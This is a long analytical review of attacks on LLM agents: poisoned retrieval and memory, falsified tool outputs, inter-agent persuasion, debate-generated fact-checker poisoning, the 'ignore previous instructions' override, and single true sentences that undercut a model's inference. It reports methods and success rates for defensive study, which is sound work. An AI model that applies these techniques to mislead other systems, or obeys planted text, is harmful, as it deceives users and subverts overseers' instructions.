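The system retrieved five texts per question. On the first dataset, about 96% of them were planted, so the model had almost no evidence for the true answer. When the system retrieved more than five, the extra texts were genuine and the attack succeeded less often. An agent that searched in several steps and wrote out a thought before each step gave the attacker's answer to 72%, 58% and 52% of the questions on the three datasets.

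In *PURPOSE*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on newer models, using a single planted document. GPT-5.2 gave the attacker's answer, or presented it as one of two plausible answers, on 52% of 100 questions from the first dataset. The rate fell to 9% with AstuteRAG, a method in which the model writes down what it already knows and reconciles it with the retrieved texts.

AstuteRAG looks for contradictions, so Wang and colleagues also tried falsehoods that contradict as little as possible. To someone asking who runs Apple, a document that simply gives another name conflicts with well-known facts. A false report that Tim Cook has just handed over to a successor leaves all those facts standing. In their notation, $F$ is the set of facts the system probably knows, $e$ the invented event, $y$ the true answer and $\tilde{y}$ the attacker's, and the event should satisfy

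$$F \cup \{e\} \not\models \bot, \qquad F \cup \{e\} \models \tilde{y}, \qquad e \models \neg y.$$

The document describes an event that is consistent with the known facts. Combined with those facts, the event leads to the attacker's answer, and by itself it rules out the true answer. With DeepSeek-V3.2, this kind of document raised the attack's success rate against AstuteRAG from 11% to 61% on the same 100 questions. With GPT-5.2, the rate rose only from 9% to 11%.

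### Falsified tool outputs

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models access to three tools and altered what the tools returned. They measured how often false content returned by a tool reached the final answer, then calculated the same rate for the questions a model could answer correctly without the tool.

| Tool | What the researchers altered | False content adopted | Adopted where the model knew the answer |
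|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | The answer, replaced by an outdated or easily confused one | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Second model that summarises documents | One main claim in each summary | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | Every printed number, scaled by a factor of up to two, with the sign reversed in half the problems | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Some of this deference is reasonable. A model's memory of who holds an office may be out of date, and a careful person would believe a fresh search result over it. But the models also abandoned more than half of their correct answers about facts that never change. All 14 had correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several named a monkey, Albert II, after reading altered search results. On a smaller set of questions, four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, adopted about half of the false search answers overall,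 and 33% to 40% where they had previously answered correctly.

Models seem to adopt false results partly because they come from a tool. Six models adopted 40.2% of the false calculations when the code executor returned them, but only 1.8% when the same outputs appeared as information from the user. The two setups also differed in whether the model could call tools, so the source of the outputs may not explain the whole gap.

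### What the traces showed

Two of the models, both reasoning versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, provided full reasoning traces. In runs where the larger model passed on a false calculation, 96.0% of its traces mentioned a conflict and 64.2% included the correct value. For the smaller model, the figures were 87.9% and 73.0%. In web search, the traces mentioned a conflict in about half to three fifths of the runs where the models passed on a false answer, and mentioned the correct answer less often. GPT and Gemini models provided only summaries of their reasoning, which mentioned the correct value less often still, except for one Gemini model.

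So the counterargument was often in the trace, but the model did not act on it. Only 4.2% of the final answers that repeated a false search result or calculation included a warning. These percentages cover only runs that ended in the false answer, so they show that noticing a conflict is not enough to repair it, but they don't measure how often it helps. Reasoning did help overall, since both Qwen3 models adopted false search answers about 18 percentage points less often than the versions that answer without written reasoning.

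*Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) describes a case that follows the same pattern, except that the agent's memory supplied a false rule rather than a false fact. The memory had linked the word "Tuesday" with doubling a number, so the agent answered 122 to a problem even though it recognised that the right answer was 61.

### How a false premise spreads

Agents often have to find one fact in order to look up the next. *Salience Induction against Multi-Hop RAG Agents* (2026) gives the arithmetic. If an attacker can make lookup $i$ go wrong with probability $p_i$, the lookups are independent, and one error spoils the result, then over $k$ lookups

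$$P(\text{chain corrupted}) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{k}(1 - p_i).$$

If each of three lookups has a 0.3 probability of going wrong, the chain fails about 66% of the time. Later lookups seldom expose the error. An agent that has settled on the wrong company searches for that company's founder, and the result may be true and consistent with the rest of its reasoning. The attack in that paper misleads with true statements, but the calculation applies to any wrong intermediate answer.

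*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) separates an agent's initial error from its spread to another agent. An attacker misled one agent, the worker, which reported its conclusion to a second agent, the aggregator. The aggregator saw neither the attack nor the original source. All five aggregators tested adopted the worker's error at similar rates, and none made an error in 780 trials with an honest worker. When the aggregators also received the source, they made no errors, although the workers were misled as often as before.

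*From Spark to Fire* (2026) counts a falsehood as adopted only if an agent commits to it or relies on it as a premise, because an agent can repeat a falsehood without reasoning from it. Searching later messages for the false sentence can miss the falsehood's spread, since an agent may adopt it without restating it.

Memory can carry a false premise into other tasks. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) planted text in one tool output and then gave the agent a series of ordinary tasks, each in a new session. Across five memory systems, the agent carried out the attacker's aim in at least one later session in 15% to 46% of runs. The planted texts were mainly instructions, so these figures measure how long planted text influences an agent more than how readily agents believe false facts. But an instruction can become a false premise about what the user wants when it is stored.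 In one of the paper's examples, an email's instruction to forward invoices enters memory as the user's own preference.

Correcting a false premise works best early in the reasoning. In *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) put false equations into users' maths questions and tested eight older models. By default, the models followed the false equation in 41.75% of cases and tried to correct it in 14.5%. The researchers also inserted corrections at different points in the reasoning, and those near the start recovered the most accuracy. After a late correction, the agent must also withdraw any conclusions it drew from the false premise, which requires a record of what each conclusion depends on.

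### When a conclusion becomes a premise

In the electricity bill example, the agent first infers $g$, that the bill is genuine, and then infers from $g$ that the money is due. In everyday speech, someone who denies $g$ is denying a premise of the second step, but in ASPIC+ only an argument against a starting statement counts as undermining. Because the agent inferred $g$, an argument for $\neg g$ is a rebuttal.

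Whether an invented report that Tim Cook has handed over leadership of Apple counts as a premise attack depends on what the agent starts from. It is a premise attack if the agent holds "Tim Cook runs Apple" as a premise. If the agent instead infers this from an article that described him as chief executive when it was written, the report rebuts the inference.

Under the ranking of whole arguments used for the bill, classifying an attack as undermining rather than rebutting does not by itself change the outcome, because preferences govern both. Storing a conclusion can change the outcome. Suppose the agent saves $g$ to memory without the bill or the address match, and reads it back a week later as an ordinary premise. An argument for $\neg g$ now undermines it. But a report that the supplier has given up its email address no longer has any effect, because it challenges $r_1$, the rule that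 led from the matching address to $g$, and the stored version does not use that rule. The payment would remain justified despite a true warning that should have stopped it. The same happens when a worker sends an aggregator its conclusion without the evidence.

Memory systems can also remove the uncertainty from the conclusions they store. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) planted a tentative remark that a user called Alice had become an administrator. Two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, rewrote it as fact every time, while a store that kept the original wording never did. With the mem0 version in memory, an agent handling Alice's access requests granted every one that an administrator would be allowed. The same rewriting can happen without an attacker, to a remark that was once true but is now out of date.

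### Checking truth and origin

Anyone can check a premise without knowing what the agent will infer from it. A fact checker can look up the amount of a bill, and a log can show which tool supplied the figure. Premise attacks are therefore the natural target for fact checking, corroboration and provenance labels, which record where a statement came from. True but misleading statements would still pass a fact check.

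Corroboration has the best results. When Kwon gave the access agent an authoritative directory as well as the poisoned memory, three models decided every case correctly. The directory was reliable by design, so the experiment did not test a second source that an attacker had also compromised.

An agent without a second source has little basis for judging whether a premise is true. In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had one model answer questions using only a memory that a team of agents had written. When the memory contained a false belief and nothing that contradicted it, the model asserted the falsehood in 97% to 99% of 553 probes. When the memory also contained a true belief, the model gave only the false answer in 15% of 160 probes and both answers in another 46.

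Asking the same source again can give false reassurance. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, found that retries helped data-analysis agents when a tool returned a plausible error only once. When the tool kept returning the error, agents checked and still adopted the wrong answer. Consulting several sources can also give false reassurance, because they may all be copies of one. Li and colleagues tested rules that count only independent support. These rules blocked word-for-word copies of a false claim but usually admitted a reworded copy. Even a rule given perfect information about who had copied whom admitted a false claim when a second source had restated it independently.

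Labels help only if they are accurate and the model acts on them. Li and colleagues' most effective rule admitted claims from authoritative types of source. It blocked a false web text completely, but when they labelled the same text as an official register, the model reading the memory adopted the falsehood in 70% of cases. Yang, Song and colleagues attached a "Low" reliability label to false search results and told six models to take it into account, which reduced adoption of the false results only from 75.4% to 70.3%. In Kwon's tests, the wording mattered more than the named source. Most models granted as many requests when the memory contained "a user states" as when it cited a system of record, but far fewer when it contained "probably".

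Stronger warnings can also stop an agent from acting on correct information. When Kwon told the access agent not to trust its memory, wrongful grants fell to zero, but the agent referred every request to a human even when the memory was correct. In Li and colleagues' main test, the rules that count independent support also excluded most true claims, admitting only 5% to 13% of them compared with 12% to 31% of the false ones.

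## Attacks that assert a contrary conclusion

An attacker can give an agent a reason to conclude the opposite while leaving its existing evidence intact. For example, after reading the planted report that the electricity supplier had already received 84 euros, the agent could still believe the bill was genuine but doubt that any money was due. The contrary reason may be a bare answer, an argument, or the disagreement of other agents. Treating the experiments below as tests of rebutting attacks is again an interpretation, and it fits some better than others.

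### How strong a contrary reason has to be

If Smith and Jones are equally reliable but disagree about whether it is raining, an agent should remain undecided. A contrary reason justifies reversing a conclusion only if it ranks above the reason supporting that conclusion.

Probability gives the same answer and also shows how much more a reversal takes. Suppose an agent starts with no view on whether a shipment has arrived. The carrier's "delivered" entry is $\lambda_1$ times as likely if the goods have arrived as if they have not. The warehouse log, which shows no arrival, is $\lambda_2$ times as likely if they have not arrived as if they have. If the two records are independent,

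$$\text{odds that the goods have arrived} = \frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_2}.$$

With $\lambda_1 = 4$, the entry alone makes the agent 80% confident that the goods are there. A log of equal strength brings the odds back to even. To make the agent 80% confident that the goods are *not* there, $\lambda_2$ has to be 16, the square of $\lambda_1$.

The strengths of two independent witnesses against arrival, each as strong as the tracking entry, would also multiply to 16 and justify the reversal. Two agents that both read the same planted page would count as one witness. The argument graph does not combine strengths this way, so ten rebuttals of equal rank leave a conclusion undecided, just as one does.

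### Planted answers

In a preemptive-answer attack, the model receives an answer before it begins to reason, and that answer biases its reasoning. *Beyond Content Safety* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists this older attack among those that hijack reasoning, and describes the planted text as an innocuous-looking false premise. The attack can also be classed as a rebuttal, because the planted answer is a premise in an argument for the wrong conclusion, and that argument rebuts the one the model would otherwise have made.

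An attack that asserts a contrary conclusion before the model has reasoned is awkward to classify, because there is no inference yet to defeat, though the model may already have an answer. In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso trained simple classifiers on models' internal activations from just before the written reasoning began, and found evidence that instruction-tuned models had often already settled on an answer. In a related experiment on Gemma-2 9B, a small older model, *post hoc reasoning in chain of thought* reports that pushing the activations towards a wrong answer changed both the final answer and the reasoning, and that the model sometimes invented facts to support the wrong answer.

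Neither experiment used planted text, but they suggest that a planted answer could replace the model's own early answer, and that the model would then write reasons for it. If so, a bare contrary claim could lead the model to write a false premise that the attacker never wrote, and a monitor that tried to trace the premise to its source would not find one.

### Persuasion between agents

*Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could argue each other out of correct answers. The study used seven models and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Three of the models could also run with their thinking (the reasoning a model writes before it answers) switched off. The persuader had to treat a wrong answer as true and explain why it made sense. The listener then answered the question with this message in its prompt. The study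 counted only questions the listener had first answered correctly, and an attempt succeeded if the listener switched to the persuader's answer.

Listeners resisted better when they could think. Thinking lowered the success rate by 3.4 percentage points on average when the persuader sent only its message, and by 10.4 points when the persuader sent its thinking as well. But sending the thinking made persuaders far more effective, raising their success rate by about 21 points. To find out why, the researchers replaced the thinking with other material in one pairing of small models:

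| Sent along with the persuader's message | Listener adopted the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own thinking | 65.8% |
| Padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random tokens of the same length | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Another model's thinking on the same question | 32.4% |

Padding supports no conclusion, so a careful reasoner would ignore it. But it worked almost as well as the thinking, and its effect grew with length, from 47.0% at 20 tokens to 67.8% at 1,000. These attacks worked without giving the listener any better reason to change its answer. Content still mattered, since adding another model's thinking was less effective than adding nothing, perhaps because it conflicted with the message.

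One persuaded model was asked which animals most influenza pandemics come from. The persuader argued that the answer was "humans" because a virus causes a pandemic only once it has adapted to people. In its trace, the persuaded model repeated this argument and acknowledged that the original host, which the question asked about, might be a bird or a pig, but it still answered "humans".

Listeners had to reply with one letter from A to D, so the results don't show when a model was left in doubt, which is the outcome that matters most when the opposing reasons are equally strong. The correct answer was always A and the wrong one always D. Reversing these positions changed the success rates but not the pattern across models. The prompt also left out the listener's first answer and any reasons for it, so it contained no argument against the persuader's.

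On matters of opinion, Zhao and colleagues counted a neutral reply as a success for the persuader whenever the listener had started out for or against the claim. But a good counterargument should often move a listener from support to neutral. Their finding that models are easier to persuade on opinions than on facts therefore does not separate poor resistance from what may be reasonable doubt.

On opinion questions, an argument can persuade a model more often when it passes through other models first. In tests, Llama-3-8B persuaded DeepSeek-R1 in 10.9% of cases directly, 31.7% through two intermediaries, and 21.2% through three. On factual questions, intermediaries made little difference. A final agent that sees only the last message cannot tell that the opinion came from an agent earlier in the chain. The harder case, in which several agents read the same misleading qualification and then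 debate, belongs with attacks on the link between evidence and conclusion.

As a defence, Zhao and colleagues prompted the listener to identify misleading, incorrect or irrelevant statements in the message, explain why they should not affect its reasoning, and then answer from its own knowledge. Listeners given this prompt switched less often and kept their correct answers more often. Some of the gain may come from writing anything before answering, because the ordinary prompt allowed only a single letter. A listener that ignored all messages would also have scored perfectly, because every persuader in the test was wrong. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt can suppress useful changes of mind and that a persuader who adapts to it may get around it.

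### Poisoning a fact-checker through debate

In *Debate to Deceive*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) produce the contrary argument through a debate between two agents. One agent argues for the true verdict on a factual claim and the other for the false verdict, and both adjust their use of logic, emotion and appeals to authority as the debate goes on. The attack then places the closing passage for the false verdict in the evidence field of a fact-checking model, and succeeds if the model returns that verdict.

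The claims came from four datasets covering general knowledge, health, climate and science. Three small models returned the false verdict every time, and Llama 3.1-8B did so 88% of the time. With the larger Qwen3-32B in every role, 98.8% of 800 attacks succeeded. One defence uses a question with a known answer to detect tampering. It blocked none of another 800 attacks.

Huang and colleagues applied two controls to the Qwen3-32B figures. The attacking agent sometimes argued for the true side by mistake, so they counted a success only if the passage supported the false verdict. They also reran the fact-checker without any passage on a sample of 487 trials, and estimated that it would have given the false verdict unaided in 23.5% of cases. After they excluded such cases, the attack still succeeded in 99.0% of the remaining 1,224 trials, so it was changing verdicts that the fact-checker would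 otherwise have got right.

However, the fact-checker gave up only its own background knowledge, because it had no genuine evidence. It saw just the claim and the planted passage, and had to choose between two verdicts. A fact-checker is supposed to let evidence override its memory, and here all the evidence came from the attacker. The result shows that a fluent one-sided case is enough to flip a verdict, but not what happens when the fact-checker has to weigh that case against an equally good one.

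The debate strategy made little difference. The attack succeeded 97.9% of the time when the agents learned their rhetorical style and 95.6% when they picked it at random. With no opposing evidence, almost any competent argument for the false side seems to be enough for the attack to succeed.

### Does an argument add anything to a bare claim?

For the closest comparison, in the same experiments, Huang and colleagues adapted an existing injection method to simply assert the false verdict to the fact-checker. Without defences, this succeeded in 45% to 69% of cases on the four small models, which was 31 to 48 percentage points lower than the rate for the debated passages. When another language model screened the input for signs of an attack, the injected verdict never succeeded, while the debated passages always did. This is some evidence that giving reasons helps an attacker, especially against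 a filter that looks for suspicious text.

But the two methods also differed in ways besides their reasons. The injected verdict worked more like an order than a claim, and the debating agent could rewrite a failed passage after seeing the fact-checker's reply. Attacks could also succeed without arguments. A third method, which reused a small set of fixed templates, succeeded every time when there were no defences, though the known-answer test stopped it completely.

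Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that the conclusion matters more than the reasons. When they masked the words that stated the conclusion but left the explanation in place, a model that had been persuaded no longer was. They point out that masking may have removed the only mention of which answer to pick. Their padding tests cannot settle whether the conclusion matters more, because every version still contained the persuader's original argument. A better experiment would keep the source, length and number of attempts the same, vary only whether the message gives reasons, and let the model answer that it cannot tell.

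### Two readings of "ignore previous instructions"

The best-known injected phrase is an instruction to ignore previous instructions and do something else. Although it concerns what to do rather than what is true, one can still write it as an argument. In the electricity-bill example, rule $r_3$ leads from the user's request and the amount due to the conclusion $p$, that the agent should pay. Suppose a web page contains an instruction to ignore the user's request and do $x$ instead, where $x$ is incompatible with paying.

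On the first reading, the phrase rebuts the argument for paying. The page's instruction, $i$, is a reason for the other act, $x$, through a rule $i \Rightarrow x$. Since the two acts are incompatible, $x \rightarrow \neg p$. The agent now has one reason to pay and another not to. Ranking the arguments by source easily settles the conflict. The page ranks below the user, so the argument for paying defeats the argument against it, and the agent pays.

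On the second reading, the phrase undercuts $r_3$. Text on the page cannot change the fact that the user made the request, but it can state that the request no longer counts as a reason to act. Call this statement $k$ and let $r_6$ be the rule $k \Rightarrow \neg r_3$. If the agent accepts $r_6$, the argument for paying is defeated whatever the ranking, because preferences do not protect a rule from undercutting. The argument for $x$ then has no undefeated attacker and becomes justified. The page that redirected the payment to account Z succeeded in the same way.

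A defence that ranks instructions by source is therefore sufficient on the first reading, but on the second it also needs a rule about who may cancel an instruction. The agent could use its log, which shows that the text came from a web page, to conclude that $r_6$ does not apply. It should not make $r_3$ immune to undercutting, because the user must be able to call off the payment.

OpenAI's version of the ranking includes such a restriction. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, put the roles in the order system, developer, user, tool. Let $R$ be the set of responses still open, which at the start is every possible response, and let $S$ be the set that the next role's instructions allow. Going down the order, the model makes the replacement

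$$R \longrightarrow R \cap S \quad \text{whenever } R \cap S \neq \varnothing,$$

and otherwise ignores the conflicting instructions and leaves $R$ as it was.

Each role can only narrow the responses that the roles above it allow. A tool's output cannot cancel the user's request, because that would again allow responses the request had ruled out.

Taken literally, though, the formula allows planted instructions that don't conflict with anything. If a page contains instructions to pay the bill and also forward a copy to a stranger, the set is non-empty, so the agent would do both. A stricter policy gives tool outputs no authority to instruct the agent. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) takes this approach, placing tool outputs at the bottom of a five-level ranking. Even this policy doesn't specify how the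 agent should treat a planted decision rule that looks like information, which is an attack that adds an inference.

Ties between conflicting instructions are also resolved differently from ties between factual claims. In a prompt for a monitoring model, Guo and colleagues specify that when two instructions of the same authority conflict, the later one replaces the earlier. This is sensible for a user who changes their mind, but it makes impersonation more dangerous. A forged instruction that passes as the user's replaces what the user asked for earlier, while a false factual claim that passes as equally reliable should only create doubt.

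### How well models rank instructions by source

In *IH-Benchmark* (2026), McCauley, Kan and Martin of the AI security firm HiddenLayer tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions, five times each. On average, models obeyed the system prompt over a conflicting user 84.6% of the time, but kept to the user's task over a conflicting instruction in a tool's output only 69.6% of the time. Across configurations, the second rate ranged from 5.4% for Qwen 3 235B to 100% for Claude Opus 4.6. In a sample of 10,000 passes on the tool conflicts, models had fully or substantially completed the user's task in 96%, so they did not usually pass by refusing to work.

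Resistance also varied with the kind of instruction. Models resisted 86.8% of planted instructions to disclose another customer's support ticket, but only 45.4% of those to misreport what the tool had returned. A model can thus resist instructions to take harmful actions and still follow instructions in a tool's output to state a false conclusion.

McCauley and colleagues also varied how the planted instruction appeared, which provides some evidence about the two readings. Models resisted 75.4% of plain instructions. Formatting that made the instruction look separate from the surrounding data lowered resistance to 69.6%, and adding an acknowledgement of the genuine content did not change that rate. When the text also asked the model to pause its original task, resistance fell to 64.0%. Of the additions tested, the request to pause comes closest to withdrawing the earlier instruction, so the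 last drop fits the undercutting reading. This evidence is weak because each version kept the previous additions, and pausing a task does not cancel it. Some models showed the opposite pattern. Grok 4.20 resisted 50.6% of the plain instructions and 77.2% of those with every addition, perhaps because the additions made the attack more obvious.

A system prompt warning that tool outputs are untrusted raised average resistance from 63.4% to 76.2%. It also roughly halved the gap between the plainest and most elaborate versions, from 14.8 points to 7.9. Either reading could explain the improvement, since the warning may have lowered the rank of the planted text or stopped it from cancelling anything.

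Training can improve the ranking itself. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks in which another model kept inventing new conflicting messages. Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and the trained model resisted every attack in an internal set of prompt injections, up from 44%. It also became more robust to fake system messages, which the training had not included. Users preferred its answers slightly less often. When 127 paid testers could keep refining their attacks, they broke the original model on 36.2% of tasks and the trained one on 11.7%. Adding a monitor that checked each response reduced the trained model's rate to 7.1%.

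These training tasks mostly pit a rule, such as never printing a certain word, against a message that tries to get the model to break it. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, point out that training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA lack conflicts between two whole goals, such as an order to drop the user's task and do another. When they added such conflicts to the existing sets, models followed the ranking better, including on realistic tasks not included in training.

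## Attacks on the link between evidence and conclusion

An undercutting attack does not dispute the evidence or assert a contrary conclusion, so an agent that checks what it reads for false premises and contradictions may find neither.

In the electricity-bill example, the undercutter depended on a new claim, that the supplier had stopped using its email address, and the agent could check that claim. The one-relation attack, which Hu and colleagues published in October 2026, leaves a fact checker with less to check. The attacker adds a single sentence that the source itself is meant to support.

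### One sentence aimed at one warrant

The attacker is a language model that knows the question, the evidence and the correct answer, but not the inner workings of the model it attacks, the victim. It first reconstructs the warrants, usually unstated in the source, that lead from the evidence to the answer. It picks one that matters to the answer and whose limits are visible in the source. It then writes up to ten candidate sentences, each of which questions whether the evidence is sufficient or applicable, without stating the wrong answer. A simple word check flags names, numbers and code terms that do not occur in the source. If the attacker gets feedback, it releases the first candidate that changes the victim's answer; otherwise, it has to choose one before it sees any response.

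Ideally, the attacker's sentence follows from the source, targets one warrant and challenges only the link between evidence and conclusion. The one-warrant limit applies to what the attacker intends, since a sentence may weaken other links too.

Psychologists call this kind of deception paltering. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines it as "the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression". It differs from lying, which uses false statements, and from omission, which is passive. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) describes a similar category for AI systems, pragmatic distortion. In pragmatic distortion a single true sentence misleads the reader, whereas an arrangement of several true statements can lead the reader to a new inference.

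### When weakening one link is enough

In the argument graph, an undercutter either defeats an argument or does not. Philosophers also recognise partial defeat. McGrath, for example, counts both partial and complete loss of support for a belief as defeat. Hu and colleagues use a graded model of this kind to show when one link can reverse a verdict.

Suppose a victim gives each possible answer $y$ a score and picks the highest:

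$$s_y = \beta_y + \sum_w \alpha_{yw}\,\phi_w.$$

Here $\phi_w$ is the strength of warrant $w$, $\alpha_{yw}$ is how much that warrant counts towards answer $y$, and $\beta_y$ is the score the answer has without any warrants. Let $\gamma$ be the margin by which the correct answer $y^\star$ leads a rival $y$. The warrant's differential contribution,

$$d = (\alpha_{y^\star w} - \alpha_{yw})\,\phi_w,$$

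is how much more it adds to the correct answer than to the rival. If a sentence removes a fraction $t$ of the warrant's strength, the margin falls to $\gamma - dt$. Let $\eta$ be the largest fraction that any admissible sentence can remove. The rival can then overtake the correct answer exactly when

$$C = \frac{\eta\, d}{\gamma} > 1.$$

When there are several rivals, the one with the largest $C$ decides.

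For example, if the margin is 0.3, the contribution is 0.5 and the maximum weakening is 0.8, then $C = 0.8 \times 0.5 / 0.3 = 1.33$, so a reversal is possible. The margin reaches zero when the warrant has lost 60% of its strength, and at 80% the rival answer leads by 0.1. If no true sentence could weaken the warrant by more than half, $C$ would be 0.83 and the correct answer would still lead by 0.05.

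The formula shows why an attacker has to consider both how much a warrant contributes to the conclusion and how easily it can be weakened. A decisive warrant may be too well supported to weaken much, and one that is easy to question may contribute too little. The margin matters as much as either property, because a slight weakening will change the answer of a victim that was nearly undecided. One attack may also be able to weaken several warrants, in which case their effects add up. If the margin is 0.3 and weakening either of two warrants would reduce it by 0.2, the attack has to weaken both to reverse the verdict.

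The model also explains how a sentence that supports no answer can produce a wrong one. The sentence can lower the right answer's score without raising the rival's. For example, if a code reviewer has to answer "vulnerable" or "safe", weakening the case for "vulnerable" may leave "safe" as the default. An agent that could also answer "not established" would have another option.

The result follows almost directly from the assumption that scores add up. Nobody has measured $\gamma$, $d$ or $\eta$ inside a victim, and the warrants the attacker reconstructs may not correspond to anything the victim computes. For scores that combine in less simple ways, Hu and colleagues prove bounds that leave some cases undecided. The theorem therefore explains how one link could be enough, but experiments are needed to measure how often it is.

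### Results on medical questions and code

The medical test used 1,000 questions from PubMedQA (Jin, Dhingra and Liu, 2019), in which a model reads a research abstract and answers yes, no or maybe. The attacker's sentence appeared in the abstract as one more numbered sentence. The code test used 500 vulnerable and 500 benign functions from PrimeVul, the dataset presented in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024). Here the attacker's sentence appeared as an analyst's note, and the function was unchanged.

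OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna wrote every attack. The eighteen victims were eight OpenAI models, from GPT-4.1 nano to GPT-5.6 Terra, and ten open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 families. All rates below are averaged over models and include only questions that the victim had answered correctly before the attack and for which the attack run was complete.

| Victims | Task | Accuracy before the attack | Overturned by the first candidate | Overturned by any of ten |
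|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | Medical | 71.4% | 18.6% | 57.8% |
| Proprietary | Code | 64.0% | 24.1% | 51.9% |
| Open-weight | Medical | 64.9% | 25.8% | 66.8% |
| Open-weight | Code | 54.4% | 60.4% | 93.1% |

Across the two tasks, the best-of-ten rate averaged 54.9% for proprietary models and 80.0% for open-weight ones. Attacks without feedback succeeded less often, but across the ten models tested this way they still overturned 27% to 57% of correct medical answers and 21% to 83% of correct code verdicts. Terra was the most resistant on both tasks.

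In medicine, all five models trained to reason did worse under attack than the ordinary models they were paired with, although four had been more accurate beforehand. The reasoning version of the smallest Phi-4 model was more accurate than the ordinary version (66.3% compared with 57.9%), but attacks on it succeeded more often (80.5% compared with 58.2%). Written reasoning had reduced errors in the experiments with false search results and persuasive messages, so it may help less when the planted text is a plausible caveat. But the paired models also differ in other parts of their training, and on code the two Phi reasoning models resisted attacks slightly better than their counterparts.

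A victim's stated confidence is a poor safeguard. In the code test, the largest DeepSeek model gave a wrong answer with confidence of at least 0.8 in 75.6% of eligible cases, so an agent that acted only on confident answers would still have acted on these.

### Ten tries and one

A best-of-ten rate measures whether an attacker with ten tries and a view of the victim's answers can succeed at least once. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain why this is a different quantity from the success rate of one try. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, the probability of at least one success in $K$ tries is

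$$1 - (1-p)^K.$$

With $p = 0.05$ and $K = 10$, this is already 40%. They also showed that ordinary randomness in a model's answers can account for much of an attack's apparent success. When they sent each unmodified harmful request to an old Llama 2 model 50 times, at a setting that made its answers vary widely, the model complied at least once with 83% of the requests.

The same could happen here, since most of the victims' answers can vary between runs. If a victim occasionally changes its answer on the same abstract, some of those changes will occur within the ten tries and be counted as successes. Hu and colleagues report no test in which a victim answered the unmodified question ten times, so the best-of-ten figures include an unknown amount of this variation. It affects the rates for the first candidate and for attacks without feedback less, because they allow only one try.

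### What the controls isolate

In a smaller experiment, Luna was both attacker and victim on 100 medical and 100 code cases that it had answered correctly. The attack and two alternatives each had three tries per case. One alternative qualified a warrant that did not matter to the verdict. The other restated a detail of the evidence behind the critical warrant without questioning anything.

| Added sentence | Medical answers overturned | Code verdicts overturned |
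|---|---|---|
| Qualifies the critical warrant | 55 of 100 | 37 of 100 |
| Qualifies a peripheral warrant | 27 of 100 | 21 of 100 |
| Restates the evidence neutrally | 11 of 100 | 28 of 100 |

In the medical results, individual attack sentences succeeded 35.7% of the time and neutral restatements 4.7%, so neither random variation nor the presence of an extra sentence can explain most of the effect. Targeting the right warrant also helped, but a caveat about a peripheral warrant still overturned about a quarter of the answers.

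In code, individual attack sentences succeeded 20.0% of the time and neutral restatements 17.0%. Over three tries, the model changed its verdict on 19 functions only under the attack and on 10 only under the restatement, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.136). Perhaps any analyst's note about a critical line makes the model reconsider, or many of its verdicts were unstable to begin with. The attack succeeded more often than the caveat about a peripheral warrant, so the choice of target seems to matter in code even if the qualification adds little.

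Neither alternative was a true sentence that supported the wrong answer, so the experiment cannot show whether undercutting works better than rebutting with equally true material.

### Whether the sentences undercut

The attacker had instructions to question a link. Hu and colleagues audited the released sentences for truth and detectability, but did not check whether each one questioned a link. Classifying the whole set as undercutting attacks therefore relies on the attacker's instructions, and some sentences may fit another category better.

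One doubtful case is their own leading example, in which a note about memory bounds led the code-review assistant, Luna, to withdraw a correct finding. The finding was that a function displayed a log's contents on a web page without neutralising any code in them, so someone who could write to the log could run a script in a reader's browser.

The note gives no reason to doubt that unfiltered log text allows script injection, so it does not undercut that inference. At most, it is a very weak reason for "safe", because it rules out one of the many ways a function can be vulnerable. In Pollock's terms, that makes it closer to a rebutter, although Hu and colleagues present it as an undercutter.

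Another reading depends on why Luna first answered "vulnerable". The published account gives the verdict and its confidence, but not the reason. If Luna had suspected a memory error, the note refuted that reason, and Luna was right to drop it. Its mistake was to then answer "safe" without looking for other flaws. Because the test scored only the verdict, it would have counted this as an attack overturning a sound inference, even though Luna's first answer was right for the wrong reason.

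### Which correct answers the attack overturned

Several victims were close to chance on the code task before any attack. Half the functions were vulnerable, so a model that guesses will be right half the time, however often it guesses "vulnerable". Suppose a model recognises some functions and guesses on the rest. If its overall accuracy is $a$, the share of its correct answers that were lucky is

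$$\frac{1-a}{a}.$$

This comes to 84% at the open-weight average of 54.4%, and 45% for Terra, which scored 69.2%. The estimate simplifies by assuming that a model either knows an answer or guesses, but it shows that we can learn little from the 93.1% success rate about inferences that a model had good grounds for.

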